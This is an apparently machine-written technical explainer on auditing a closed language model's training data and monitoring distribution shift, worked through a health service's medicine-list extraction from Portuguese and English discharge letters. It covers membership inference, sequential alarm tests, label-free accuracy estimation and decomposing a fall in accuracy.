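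Developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining begins, so its merges contain no information about the later stages. The service cannot use the merges to find out whether the fine-tuning data included extraction from Portuguese documents.

### Estimating the mix from generated text

A model that has only been pretrained tends to produce the kinds of text it learned from, so its output is also evidence about its training data. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise kinds of text, such as web pages, code and books, and measured how often it confused them. They then generated text from a model with neutral prompts, classified it and used the measured confusion rates to correct the counts. This is the correction used to estimate the share of letters with an antibiotic from a model's imperfect reports, extended to more categories.

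The method was tested on eight open models with published data mixes. The scores below are 100% minus the total variation distance between the estimated and published mixes.

| Categories | Models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad kinds of text | LLaMA (two sizes), OLMo, Amber | 79–95% |
| 17 narrower kinds | Pythia (two sizes), GPT-Neo | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

A method can score well overall and still make large errors on small categories. The team ran the method unadjusted on Olmo 3, and it scored 86%. Its estimate for web text was 75.4%, close to the true 76.9%. But it put Wikipedia at 8.3% when the true share was 0.04%, about 200 times too high, and its estimate for scientific papers was too low by a factor of nine. A density ratio for either category would be wrong by the same factor. Portuguese is likely to be a small category in most models, so this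 weakness matters more to the health service than the overall score.

The score also depends on the prompts. On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, it was 94% with neutral prompts and 23% with prompts written in the style of code or exposition. Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also shift a model's output away from its pretraining mix. They have not tested the method on multilingual corpora. A chat model usually replies in the language of the question, so counting its Portuguese replies would measure the prompts more than the training data.

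*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) avoids having to choose a prompt by generating 5,000 to 10,000 texts per model from only a start marker. Across models, the estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share, while finer features of style matched less well. The high correlation means the method ranks models by share of web text in roughly the right order, but the estimates could all be too high or too low. The method also requires an interface that can generate text without an instruction.

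*WARP* (2026) uses a model's released weights to estimate the mix of data it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning is the stage the service knows least about, but it can't use this method because its model's weights are closed.

### Dating the corpus

A model's predictions can also help to date its training data, as *Dated Data* (2024) describes. The method compares how well the model predicts different dated versions of the same document. Suppose a regulator revises a medicine's leaflet every year. If the model predicts the 2023 text best, that version or copies of it were probably the most common in the training data.

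This date can differ from the latest collection date in the EU summary. A crawl from March 2025 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, so copies of the 2021 leaflet may outnumber copies of the 2025 one. The model could then give an outdated maximum dose even though its data collection ended recently. The date may also vary by subject and language. For example, Portuguese pages could be older on average than English ones. The service should compare versions of the same leaflet rather than old and new leaflets on different medicines, which are more likely to differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to age.

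### Whether a given text was included

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest score is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

A model's loss on a text is 0.69 if it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if it gives each one 25%. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss on a text is some evidence that the text was among them.

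Low loss on a text is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. A discharge letter made of standard phrases could have a low loss even if the model had never trained on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for instance by comparing a text with slightly altered copies or by looking only at its least predictable tokens. All such scores still need a baseline of texts that are known not to be in the training data (non-members) but are otherwise like the texts under suspicion.

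Suppose the service suspects that the developer trained on the public collection of clinical letters, which dates from 2022. It uses letters written after the model's release as non-members and finds that the model's loss on them is higher. The difference could mean that the model had seen the 2022 letters, but it could also arise because the newer letters mention newer medicines, which would be harder to predict even if the model had seen neither set.

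### Classifiers that never consult the model

Researchers made this mistake repeatedly in 2023 and 2024. They treated old Wikipedia articles, books or scientific papers as likely members and items that appeared after the model's training as non-members. New methods often achieved a high AUC on these test sets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

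Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried to separate members from non-members in these test sets without using the model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 on scientific abstracts to 0.997 on books from Project Gutenberg. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts, it was about 0.99, and the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. For the Gutenberg books, the classifier relied on standard text at the beginning and end, but the AUC was still 0.89 after the researchers removed the first and last tenth of each book.

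*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared "blind" classifiers, which don't use the model, with the best published results on eight test sets. The blind classifiers did better on all eight. On WikiMIA, they identified 94.7% of members (texts in the training data) while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, and the best method that used a model identified 43.2%. Even a rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%.

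Narrowing the time gap did not entirely remove the problem. One test set compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or the file name of a conference template, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and the conference had its deadline that month. A blind classifier still did slightly better than the best membership method, though both identified under 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

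A blind classifier is a classifier two-sample test, so its high scores show that the members and non-members came from different distributions. The membership methods may have detected only this shift, not whether an example was used in training.

The proper comparison randomly splits one dataset into a part used in training and a part held out. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia family of open models, has such a split. The word-count classifier performed close to chance on this split, as it should. Meeus and colleagues then tested established membership methods and five newer ones on a slightly filtered version, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. These methods also did no better than chance.

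Inferring whether a text was in the training data is difficult partly because "included" is hard to define for text. A letter that never appeared in training may be almost identical to one that did. Held-out Wikipedia articles in the Pile shared on average about a third of their seven-word sequences with the training data, and held-out code shared 77%. Developers also train on a huge corpus and use each text only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace.

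A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied it to models of up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The health service could not afford to train comparison models at the scale of a commercial model, and it does not have the developer's data to train them on.

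### Testing whole datasets

Detecting a whole dataset is easier, because many weak signals add up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for roughly how many texts a test needs:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α · e))²

Here α is the share of the dataset that the model was trained on, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, in standard deviations. The constant 2.49 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real exposure.

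If e is 0.1, the AUC for a single text would be about 0.53. The test then needs about 620 texts if the developer trained on the whole dataset, and about 62,000 if it trained on a tenth of it. These figures hold only if the auditor knows the average score of unseen texts precisely. If the auditor estimates it from a sample of equal size, the test needs twice as many texts in each group. Letters that share a template should not count as separate texts.

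The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that the sample sizes it recommended were unreliable in all nine settings that passed their checks, and they got better results by simulating the planned test in advance.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods in more realistic conditions, using models whose training data they knew:

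- LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and compares the suspect dataset with a real set of unseen texts.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same when no unseen set is available, by generating artificial texts in the style of the dataset.
- CoDeC puts another example from the dataset in front of each text. An example normally helps the model predict an unfamiliar dataset, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the model may have trained on that dataset already.

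The researchers first reported 199 correct outcomes out of 335, across 27 models, and later revised this to 201 across 25 models. About 60% were correct in both versions. The table shows the revised totals for each method, counting uncertain outcomes as incorrect.

| Models and datasets | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, samples from the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
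| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two exam benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

LLM Dataset Inference did best when the unseen texts came from a random split. On the Pile samples, it produced no false positives and four false negatives, all on Common Crawl pages.

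The method did worse on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The developers had trained this model on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged all three, probably because it detected differences in style or difficulty between each benchmark's training and test questions. It scored 12 out of 18 overall, while an auditor who always answered "not in the training data" would have scored 15, because 15 of the cases involved unseen questions.

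Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the Pile samples because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good text generator. A classifier could tell the generated texts from the real ones without using the model being tested, typically with an AUC of almost 0.9. When the generator was trained on nearly all of the relevant data, the AUC fell to about 0.55 and the method got 23 of 32 cases right, but few benchmarks have enough data to train such a generator.

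CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the training and held-out parts of a dataset. It can suggest that a model is familiar with a kind of text, but not that it trained on particular examples.

A newer test looks instead for evidence that a dataset was not in the training data. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, base it on the observation that two models not trained on a dataset tend to rank its documents similarly by difficulty. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the rank correlation between the difficulty scores of two Pythia models was 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.25 after the team trained one of the models on the articles.

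PRISM, a test of whether a target model trained on a dataset, needs a second model that is known not to have seen the dataset. The analyst trains a copy of this second model on the dataset while also teaching the copy to imitate the target. If the target's ranking of the documents is significantly closer to the original second model's than to the copy's, the analyst concludes that the target did not train on the dataset. The test correctly ruled out training on all eight datasets for four Pythia models, and did not rule it out for a model that had trained on them.

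The test's accuracy depends on the choice of the second model. With smaller second models, of 70 or 160 million parameters, the test wrongly classified three of the four datasets as not used in training. The researchers tested target models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. The method assumes that the developer used either all of a dataset or none of it, and it needs the probabilities the target model gives to each token, which only some commercial interfaces provide.

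### Positive, negative and missing results

A positive result means that the model treats the suspect texts differently from the comparison texts. An auditor can attribute this to training only after ruling out a difference between the texts themselves. On OLMo 2, six of the nine positive results from LLM Dataset Inference were wrong. Shihab and colleagues therefore require that a classifier using only the text be unable to tell the two sets apart. Six of their own comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora. Passing the check does not prove that the sets are alike, since a better classifier might find a difference that a simple one missed.

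Even a sound positive result does not show how large the effect is. If the service established that the public clinical letters were in the training data, it would know that the developer's 94% might be too high, but not whether accuracy on new letters was 93% or 70%. It should discount the figure and rely on the pharmacists' own checks.

A negative result usually means only that the test found too little evidence. On the medical models, LLM Dataset Inference missed 10 of the 14 cases in which the developers had trained on the benchmark. The auditor should therefore report how much exposure the test could have detected. Suppose the clinical collection has 1,000 letters, the average score for unseen letters is known precisely, and e is again 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives α = 2.49/(0.1 × √1,000), or 79%. The test would probably miss exposure of half the letters, so the auditor could not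 call the collection clean. Exposure to a reworded version is even harder to detect. In an experiment on a small model, Shihab and colleagues found a weaker signal from paraphrased questions than from exact copies.

A significant result from PRISM supports the conclusion that a dataset was absent from the training data, provided the second model is suitable and the developer did not train on only part of the dataset. But a result that is not significant is not evidence that the model was trained on the dataset. For example, the test was inconclusive for one set of medical papers that the target model had not seen.

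For many closed models, the auditor will get no result. The interface may return only text, without token probabilities, or the auditor may have no comparable letters known to be absent from the training data. The auditor should record the question as unanswered, not as a pass, and ask whether the developer has measured the overlap. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise conclude that statistical tests cannot replace a developer's account of where its data came from.

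The service can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy on its own letters written after the release of the exact model version it is testing, since these cannot have been in the training data. Some will repeat the wording of older letters, but so will the letters the model processes in daily use. When the developer releases a new version, the pharmacists need to check a fresh set of letters.

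## Detecting shift without any training data

The health service has no sample of the training data, but it can build a reference set of letters on which it has measured the model's accuracy. This set replaces P in the earlier formulas, so the service now checks whether new letters still resemble those in the set. The work has four steps: building the reference set, choosing what to track, setting an alarm and responding to it.

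### Building the reference set

The reference set should be a random sample of the letters the service receives, all written after the release of the model version in use. Suppose the pharmacists check 1,000 letters, 600 in Portuguese and 400 in English. They find that 70% of the Portuguese lists and 95% of the English ones are correct, which makes 80% overall, with a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. The service stores each letter with its correct list, the model's list, and the prompt, settings and model version used to produce the model's list. It needs those details to rule out later that its own staff had changed something.

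The service now has samples from both distributions, so it can calculate density ratios. Suppose another hospital joins and the Portuguese share rises from 60% to 76%. Relative to the reference set, the ratio is 0.76/0.60, or 1.27, for Portuguese and 0.24/0.40, or 0.6, for English. Expected accuracy falls to 0.24 × 95% + 0.76 × 70%, or 76%. The service can calculate this figure without anyone checking new letters, but it is correct only if accuracy within each language has not changed.

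### Choosing what to track

The inputs are the easiest thing to track, though a change in them may be harmless. The service can record each letter's language, hospital, length and medicine names as it arrives, and it can run a two-sample test against the reference set to find differences that nobody thought to record. Tracking a known feature is also sensitive. About 130 unlabelled letters per period are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 76% Portuguese, whereas detecting the resulting four-point fall in accuracy takes more than ten times as many labelled letters.

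Outputs can reveal failures even when the inputs look ordinary. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a model trained to summarise BBC news that often answered "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. Counting identical outputs would have exposed this quickly. For the letters, the service could track the number of medicines per list and the share of empty lists. These measures would miss a wrong dose, because it changes neither of them.

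Mougan Navarro's thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) distinguishes monitoring before anyone uses a prediction, when there are no labels, from monitoring afterwards, when labels may arrive. The service needs both. With input and output counts, it can stop a batch of lists before it reaches a ward. The pharmacists' checks come later, but only they measure accuracy directly. They are also the only checks that would detect a new rule about "take as needed" painkillers, because such a rule changes neither the letters nor the model's lists.

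### How many letters an accuracy alarm needs

Suppose the service compares accuracy in two windows, meaning two sets of letters that the pharmacists checked in different periods. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, each window needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

letters. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 76%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1824)/0.0016, or about 1,680. If the pharmacists check 60 random letters a day, that takes four weeks. A fall from 80% to 70% needs only about 290 letters, or five days.

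The smaller the reference set, the more letters later checks need. With 1,000 reference letters instead of 1,680, the current window would need about 4,200 letters to detect the same four-point fall, because adding current letters doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the starting accuracy.

The service might test every day rather than wait four weeks. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over 30 days the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, if the tests are independent. A daily test with 60 letters would also detect a real fall to 76% on only about one day in eight, even if the service knew the original 80% exactly. Over a month, at least one alarm would be almost certain after a real fall but also likely without one, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a fall.

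The usual correction divides the 5% among the 30 tests. This removes the excess false alarms, but the daily tests would then detect the real fall within a month less than half the time. A single test on the month's 1,800 letters would detect it about 98% of the time. The daily tests do worse because each one leaves out the evidence from earlier days.

### Tests that allow daily checking

A sequential test accumulates evidence and lets the analyst check the results at any time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents one for deployed models. The version that did best in the paper's simulations of a stable shift uses bounds derived from a betting game.

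Suppose the service tolerates up to 25% wrong lists. A bettor starts with €1 and bets on every letter that the pharmacists check. The money grows by 30% if the list is wrong and shrinks by 10% if it is right. When exactly 25% of lists are wrong, the bettor breaks even on average, because 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. In a game that is fair or unfavourable to the bettor, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20. The service raises an alarm when the money reaches €20, so the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

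The alarm sounds sooner when accuracy falls further. In this game, the alarm takes about 70 letters to sound if 40% of lists are wrong, 130 if 35% are wrong and 600 if 30% are wrong. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay depends inversely on how much the error increases.

The service may prefer to set its limit relative to the reference set, whose true error rate it knows only approximately. Podkopaev and Ramdas then calculate an upper bound on the reference error and a lower bound on the current error, and they recalculate the lower bound as labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

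lower bound on current error > upper bound on reference error + tolerance.

If 20% of 1,000 reference lists are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 22.5%. If the service adds a tolerance of five points, the lower bound has to exceed 27.5%. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% would never be enough, because it is within that tolerance.

The tolerance keeps the test from flagging harmless shifts. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a classifier trained on clean images. The only distortion that consistently raised the error rate past the limit was moving the digits within the frame, which to a person was arguably the mildest. The method makes no assumption about whether the shift is covariate, label or concept shift, and it works when labels arrive late. It needs labels for a representative sample of letters,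 so the pharmacists should choose letters at random rather than check only the ones that look difficult.

A long good period can delay the alarm. After 1,000 letters with 20% of lists wrong, the bettor has almost nothing left. If the error rate then jumps to 35%, the bettor needs about 1,500 letters instead of 130 to reach €20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. If the service starts one test each week, each with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. Each bettor then has to reach €100, which takes about 200 letters at an error rate of 35%.

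The service should decide how to respond to an alarm before one sounds. For example, the pharmacists could go back to checking every Portuguese list while they look for the cause. If the change turns out to be permanent, the service needs a new reference set, but it should keep the original accuracy as its standard. Otherwise accuracy could fall by four points four times, from 80% to 64%, without any single fall exceeding the five-point tolerance.

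### Combining pharmacists' labels with a model's

A second model can make the pharmacists' labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the second model to label many examples and a few human labels to correct its mistakes. Suppose a second model extracts its own list from 1,500 letters and disagrees with the first model on 15% of them. On another 100 random letters, the two models disagree on 17, but the pharmacists find that the first model got 22 wrong. The estimated error rate is

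15% + (22% − 17%) = 20%.

The first term is precise because it covers many letters, and the term in brackets corrects its bias. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, but a bad model makes the correction so noisy that the extra letters add little precision. Zhang and colleagues use such estimates in the sequential test.

One experiment tested the method on a small language model answering questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. Harder questions were introduced from step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with the combined method. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at step 450. The delay after crossing the limit fell from about 250 steps to 170 at best. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and reducing that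 to 5% would make the delay longer.

Adding more unlabelled letters eventually stops helping. *PRECISE* (2026), which applied the same idea to evaluating search results, found that with 30 human labels, 3,000 unlabelled queries worked almost as well as 60,000. Past that point, the service would gain more from having a pharmacist spend another afternoon labelling letters.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

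Some methods need no new labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced one called average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of the reference set above it equals the model's accuracy on that set. If 80% of the reference lists are correct, the threshold is the confidence that 80% of them exceed, say 0.62. If 71% of next month's lists exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 71%.

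Garg and colleagues tested ATC on classifiers for images and short texts. On most shifts, such as blurred photographs or newly collected test sets, its estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. The average error rose to about 7 to 18 points when the new data contained subtypes missing from the original data, such as new breeds within a known category of animal. Letters from a hospital with an unfamiliar style are more like the new breeds than the blurred photographs.

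A language model that writes out a list has no single confidence score, so the analyst has to build one from its token probabilities. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, did this for nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. At each token, they calculated the entropy of the 20 most probable options, which is low when one option dominates. They calibrated their estimators on one to four science and mathematics benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others. The best versions of ATC had a median error of 8 to 9 points.

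An error of that size is twice the four-point fall the service wants to detect. The estimate could still reveal the fall if its error stayed the same every month, but the service would need labels to confirm that the error was constant. The method is more useful for finding a language or hospital where accuracy is far below the rest. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) that label-free rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the model used to predict errors was right about where they occurred.

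The choice of calibration data mattered more than the choice of estimator. The more flexible estimators that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried had a median error of 20 to 27 points when calibrated on one benchmark, and 6 to 16 when calibrated on four. Calibration worked best when the model got roughly 40% to 65% of the examples right, probably because the estimator then saw plenty of both successes and failures. English letters alone, where 95% of the lists were correct, would be a poor basis for estimating accuracy in Portuguese.

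The link between confidence and quality also varies by model. In a second experiment, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real conversations in 11 categories and had another language model score the responses. For four of the nine models, the estimates closely followed the scores across categories (correlations of 0.79 to 0.91). The other five showed no reliable relationship, even though most of them had done well on the benchmarks. The health service would have to validate the method on its own model and letters before relying on it.

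Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every shift. Knowing all the old inputs and answers, and all the new inputs, is not enough to calculate accuracy on the new inputs unless something else determines their right answers. If the painkiller rule changed, for example, ATC would still estimate 80% accuracy even though the true accuracy had dropped.

Label-free sequential tests have the same limitation. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates a threshold to control false alarms. This worked across several kinds of shift, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. In their test on increasingly noisy images, a different label-free method raised no alarm during the experiment, although the error had passed the limit and the methods with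 labels detected it.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between models is another substitute for labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that when accuracy on new data is a linear function of accuracy on old data across a group of models, the agreement between pairs of them often follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

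Suppose three models extract lists from the reference letters and from a new batch.

| Pair of models | Agreement on reference letters | Agreement on new letters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 79% |
| B and C | 80% | 67% |
| A and C | 70% | 55% |

The line is new = 1.2 × reference − 29, where both values are percent accuracy. A ten-point difference on the reference letters therefore corresponds to 12 points on the new ones, and a model with 80% accuracy on the reference set should have about 67% on the new batch. The real method first applies a standard transformation to the percentages, which makes the points fit a line better.

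When the questions in a reading test moved from the original Wikipedia passages to newer Wikipedia passages, news articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by 1.6% to 6.6% of the true scores, compared with 4% to 24% for ATC. These results exclude cases in which the agreement points did not lie close to a line. In one excluded case, tissue images came from different hospitals, and accuracy did not follow a line either, so an analyst can at least take a poor fit as a sign not to use the estimate.

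The method also needs models that make different enough mistakes. Saxena and colleagues produced them by fine-tuning several copies of one model, each with a different random starting point for its final layer, or by fine-tuning models from different developers on the same task. Changing only the order or selection of the fine-tuning examples left the copies too similar, so they agreed on new data even where they were wrong. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the team did not test it on long written outputs. A health service that queries one closed model as supplied would have to fine-tune several others to apply the method, and would then need evidence that the closed model followed the same line.

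### Signals of unfamiliar input

Other signals concern the input text rather than the correctness of the answer. The most common is perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a proxy for unfamiliarity. For OLMo, statements with low perplexity did tend to contain phrases that were common in the training corpus.

But, as with membership inference, a high probability does not show that a text is familiar. Researchers first noticed this with image models. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) recounts that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were simpler images, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

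Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explained the result by distinguishing probable inputs from typical ones. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never come up, because nearly all actual sequences contain about 70 heads. The average loss per toss is 0.36 for the all-heads sequence and about 0.61 for a typical one, so a test that flagged only high losses would accept the all-heads sequence as normal.

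A discharge letter that repeats one line because of a software fault could also have very low perplexity. The service should therefore compare perplexity with the usual range for each language in the reference set, and flag values above or below that range. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) searched a language model's training corpus for passages to which the model had assigned high probabilities, and therefore low perplexity. They found no match for a substantial portion of them.

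Averaging the loss over a whole letter also hides small but important surprises. If a new brand name takes up four tokens of a 400-token letter and raises the loss on each from 2 to 8, the average loss rises by only 0.06. The model might misread the name even though the letter's average loss looks ordinary.

Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to them to score how unfamiliar a new conversation is. This distance measures how far the conversation's hidden states are from the average for known conversations, and it gives more weight to differences in directions where the known conversations vary little. The paper also uses disagreement between several safety classifiers as a sign of unfamiliar input.

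The easiest signal to obtain is whether the model repeats its answer. The service can send the same letter five times and refer it to a pharmacist if the lists differ. But a model that misreads "SOS" on a Portuguese prescription may do so every time. Agreement between different models doesn't directly measure accuracy either. When Saxena and colleagues used raw agreement to estimate accuracy on the shifted reading tests, the error was 23% to 27%.

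Most of these signals need more than the text of the model's answer.

| Signal | What the service needs from the interface | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the letter | Probabilities for the tokens of the input | Unfamiliar text that is easy to predict |
| Distance between hidden states | The model's internal numbers | Errors on letters close to the known ones |
| Entropy of the extracted list | Probabilities for the tokens of the output | Confident errors |
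| Consistency of repeated answers | Text only, but several queries per letter | Errors the model repeats every time |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 710 working connections to models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Only 23% returned any probabilities, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most probable options for each output token. Reading hidden states requires access to the weights. The health service could calculate perplexity and hidden states with an open model instead, but the scores would show which letters are unfamiliar to the open model, whose training data may differ from the closed model's.

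### When the model changes instead of the letters

The provider can also cause a fall in accuracy, a rise in entropy or a change in the outputs by altering the model or the software that runs it. On a graph, this looks the same as a change in the letters. Providers usually offer fixed versions, but customers cannot easily verify that a version stays fixed.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 connections from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over successive days. They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per connection every 14 months. Almost all involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 connections. When the team asked four providers about earlier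 suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

In tests on models that the researchers had altered, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method does not show what changed or whether accuracy suffered, and it works only where the interface returns probabilities.

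With a text-only interface, the service can rerun the same 200 reference letters every month. If the lists change by more than they normally do between runs, the cause must be the model, its software or the service's own settings. The pharmacists have already labelled these letters, so the service can also recalculate accuracy on them. That figure is only a first check, because a new version of the model might have seen the letters in training. After any change to the model, software or settings, the service should recalibrate its confidence thresholds. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that even a different prompt or answer format can shift entropy without changing the model's ability.

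### When the reference set is already unfamiliar

All of these methods detect change since the reference set was collected, not distance from the training data, so they miss any shift that was already present in the reference set. Suppose the developer's corpus contained almost no Portuguese clinical text, and the model gets 30% of the service's Portuguese lists wrong. A year later, the mix of letters and the error rate are the same. Every density ratio relative to the reference set is 1, and the two-sample tests find no difference, although most of the letters are unlike anything the model learned from.

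The reference labels show that 30% of the Portuguese lists are wrong, though not why. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test therefore allows the service to set a minimum accuracy for each language as well as a limit on change. With a minimum of 85%, Portuguese would fail on the first day.

A minimum does not help with content too rare to appear in the reference set. If a medicine occurs in one letter in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 letters has an 82% chance of not including it. Even if the model gets the medicine wrong every time, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points, which no practical alarm would detect. The pharmacists have to look for such letters deliberately, for example by searching the archive for medicines that are rare in the stand-in corpus. They should record these results separately so that they do not distort the accuracy measured on the random sample.

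## Finding out why accuracy fell

Suppose the health service had collected its reference set when 90% of its letters were in English, before it took over the hospitals that write in Portuguese. The model got 7.5% of the lists from that set wrong. A year later, 60% of the letters are in Portuguese, the pharmacists find that 24% of lists are wrong, and the accuracy alarm sounds.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the model makes mistakes on unfamiliar letters, the service can give it more examples of them or stop using it for those letters. If the rule about "take as needed" painkillers has changed, the service needs new instructions and letters labelled under the new rule. More examples labelled under the old rule would reinforce the mistake.

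### Dividing the loss into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how to measure how much each cause contributed to a fall in accuracy. The method needs labelled examples from deployment and from a source, normally data like the model's training data. Here, the service's old reference set has to be the source.

To find out whether the answers have changed, the analyst compares error rates on the same kinds of input before and after. This works only for inputs that occur on both sides. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

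s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p(x) is how common a kind of input is in the source, and q(x) is how common it is in deployment. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Language | Share in source | Share in deployment | pq/(p + q) | Share in S | Error in source | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 40% | 0.277 | 76.4% | 5% | 9% |
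| Portuguese | 10% | 60% | 0.086 | 23.6% | 30% | 34% |

The calculation then goes from the old error rate to the new one, changing one thing at a time.

| Mix of letters | Error rates | Wrong lists | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 7.5% | | |
| S | Source | 10.9% | 3.4 points | Harder inputs that both sides share |
| S | Deployment | 14.9% | 4.0 points | Changed answers |
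| Deployment | Deployment | 24.0% | 9.1 points | Inputs that are rare in the source |

The three increases add up to the full 16.5 points. In general, if R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the error rates on inputs of kind x in the source and in deployment, the change in error is

Σ [s(x) − p(x)] R_P(x) + Σ s(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] + Σ [q(x) − s(x)] R_Q(x).

With many features instead of one, the analyst can compute the weights with the classifier that estimates density ratios. The classifier gives each letter a probability c of coming from deployment. If the two samples are equal in size, the analyst weights each source letter by c and each deployment letter by 1 − c.

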